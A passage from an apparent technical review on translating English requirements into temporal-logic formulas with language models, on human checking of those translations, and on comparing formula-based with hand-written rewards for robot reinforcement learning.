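Fang and colleagues give an example of how a plausible formula can go wrong. The requirement is that whenever z₂ leaves the range from −0.5 to 0.5 during the first 500 time units, z₁ must exceed 1 within the next 200 and stay there for at least 50. GPT-4 on its own produced

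eventually[0,500] (z₂ < −0.5 or z₂ > 0.5) implies (eventually[0,200] (z₁ > 1) and always[0,50] (z₁ > 1))

The formula contains all the right numbers, but it starts with "eventually" instead of "always", so everything after "implies" refers to the start of the run. If z₂ leaves its range at time 300, the formula requires z₁ to have been above 1 from time 0 to 50, and requires nothing after time 300.

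Accuracy figures can also mislead because a formula can be well formed and still have the wrong meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a system for a different temporal logic, LTL, produced well-formed output 93.7 per cent of the time, but the formula was equivalent to the intended one in only 27.8 per cent of cases.

The other is that many tests use placeholders for the predicates. English and Walker (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, point out that older benchmarks with near-perfect results don't test whether each predicate is connected to something in the actual environment. *GinSign* (2025) tested two existing translators in three settings. The translators got the logical structure right in 95 to 100 per cent of cases, but got both the structure and the predicates right in only 39 to 74 per cent. An STL translator also has to find the right signal and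 threshold.

For now, a person has to check every translation, and Siu and colleagues' participants approved too many bad specifications. Checking a translation may be easier than their task, because it only requires comparing a formula with a sentence. Siu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people made many mistakes translating English into LTL but did well translating LTL into English. Reading the formula back in English could expose GPT-4's misplaced "eventually", but not a missing visit clause if the original sentence did not mention visits either. Interactive systems such as *ClarifySTL* (2026) try to clarify the requirement itself during translation.

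### The decisions in a hand-written reward

Writing a reward by hand requires most of the same decisions, but the decisions are harder to see in the result. Atasever and colleagues note that a reward that works well often mixes distances, rules about contact, bonuses for success and schedules made for one task. Suppose the charging robot gets 1 for each arrival at the charger and loses 0.02 for every minute since its last charge. How long it stays away then depends on both numbers, the discount factor and whatever else earns a reward, and the 15-minute limit appears nowhere in the program. A designer can find the limit in the formula and change it to 10 minutes, although the agent still has to be retrained.

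A designer can also test a formula before training anything by running a monitor on a few recorded or invented runs whose verdict is obvious, such as one that completes the task, one that stands still and one that arrives a minute late. The monitor scores them almost instantly. The return clause would fail this test because standing still gets a score of 3. The misprinted predicates for the central region would also fail because they give the exact centre a score of −2. Siu and colleagues likewise recommend showing people example runs alongside a specification. The total reward of such runs is just as easy to compute, but it only ranks them unless there is a value that separates success from failure.

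After training, the same formula can measure how often the agent does what the designer asked, even if the agent learned from a different reward. A designer who starts with a hand-written reward has to write a separate test of success.

Even with a formula, the designer still has to do some reward design, choosing settings such as β, slice length or bonus size, which can change which behaviour the agent learns. With STL, the designer has to both state the requirement and make it learnable, but can at least check the stated requirement separately.

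The evidence about which approach takes less effort is indirect. Fang and colleagues assume, rather than show, that writing STL by hand is time-consuming and error-prone. They do report that seven trained annotators spent two months checking formulas for their dataset of 16,000 examples. If the annotators worked full time, that comes to about 8 minutes per accepted example, including the time spent on rejected ones. This estimate covers only comparing a formula with a sentence, not deciding what to require.

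Comparisons of learning results give some hints about how much work a formula saves. In Li and colleagues' simulations, using robustness as the reward clearly beat a tuned distance reward for visiting several goals in order, but not for reaching a single goal, so a formula is unlikely to save much work on simple tasks. To measure the effort directly, researchers would have to assign engineers to write either formulas or rewards for the same tasks, and record the hours and failed training runs until the agent did what was wanted.
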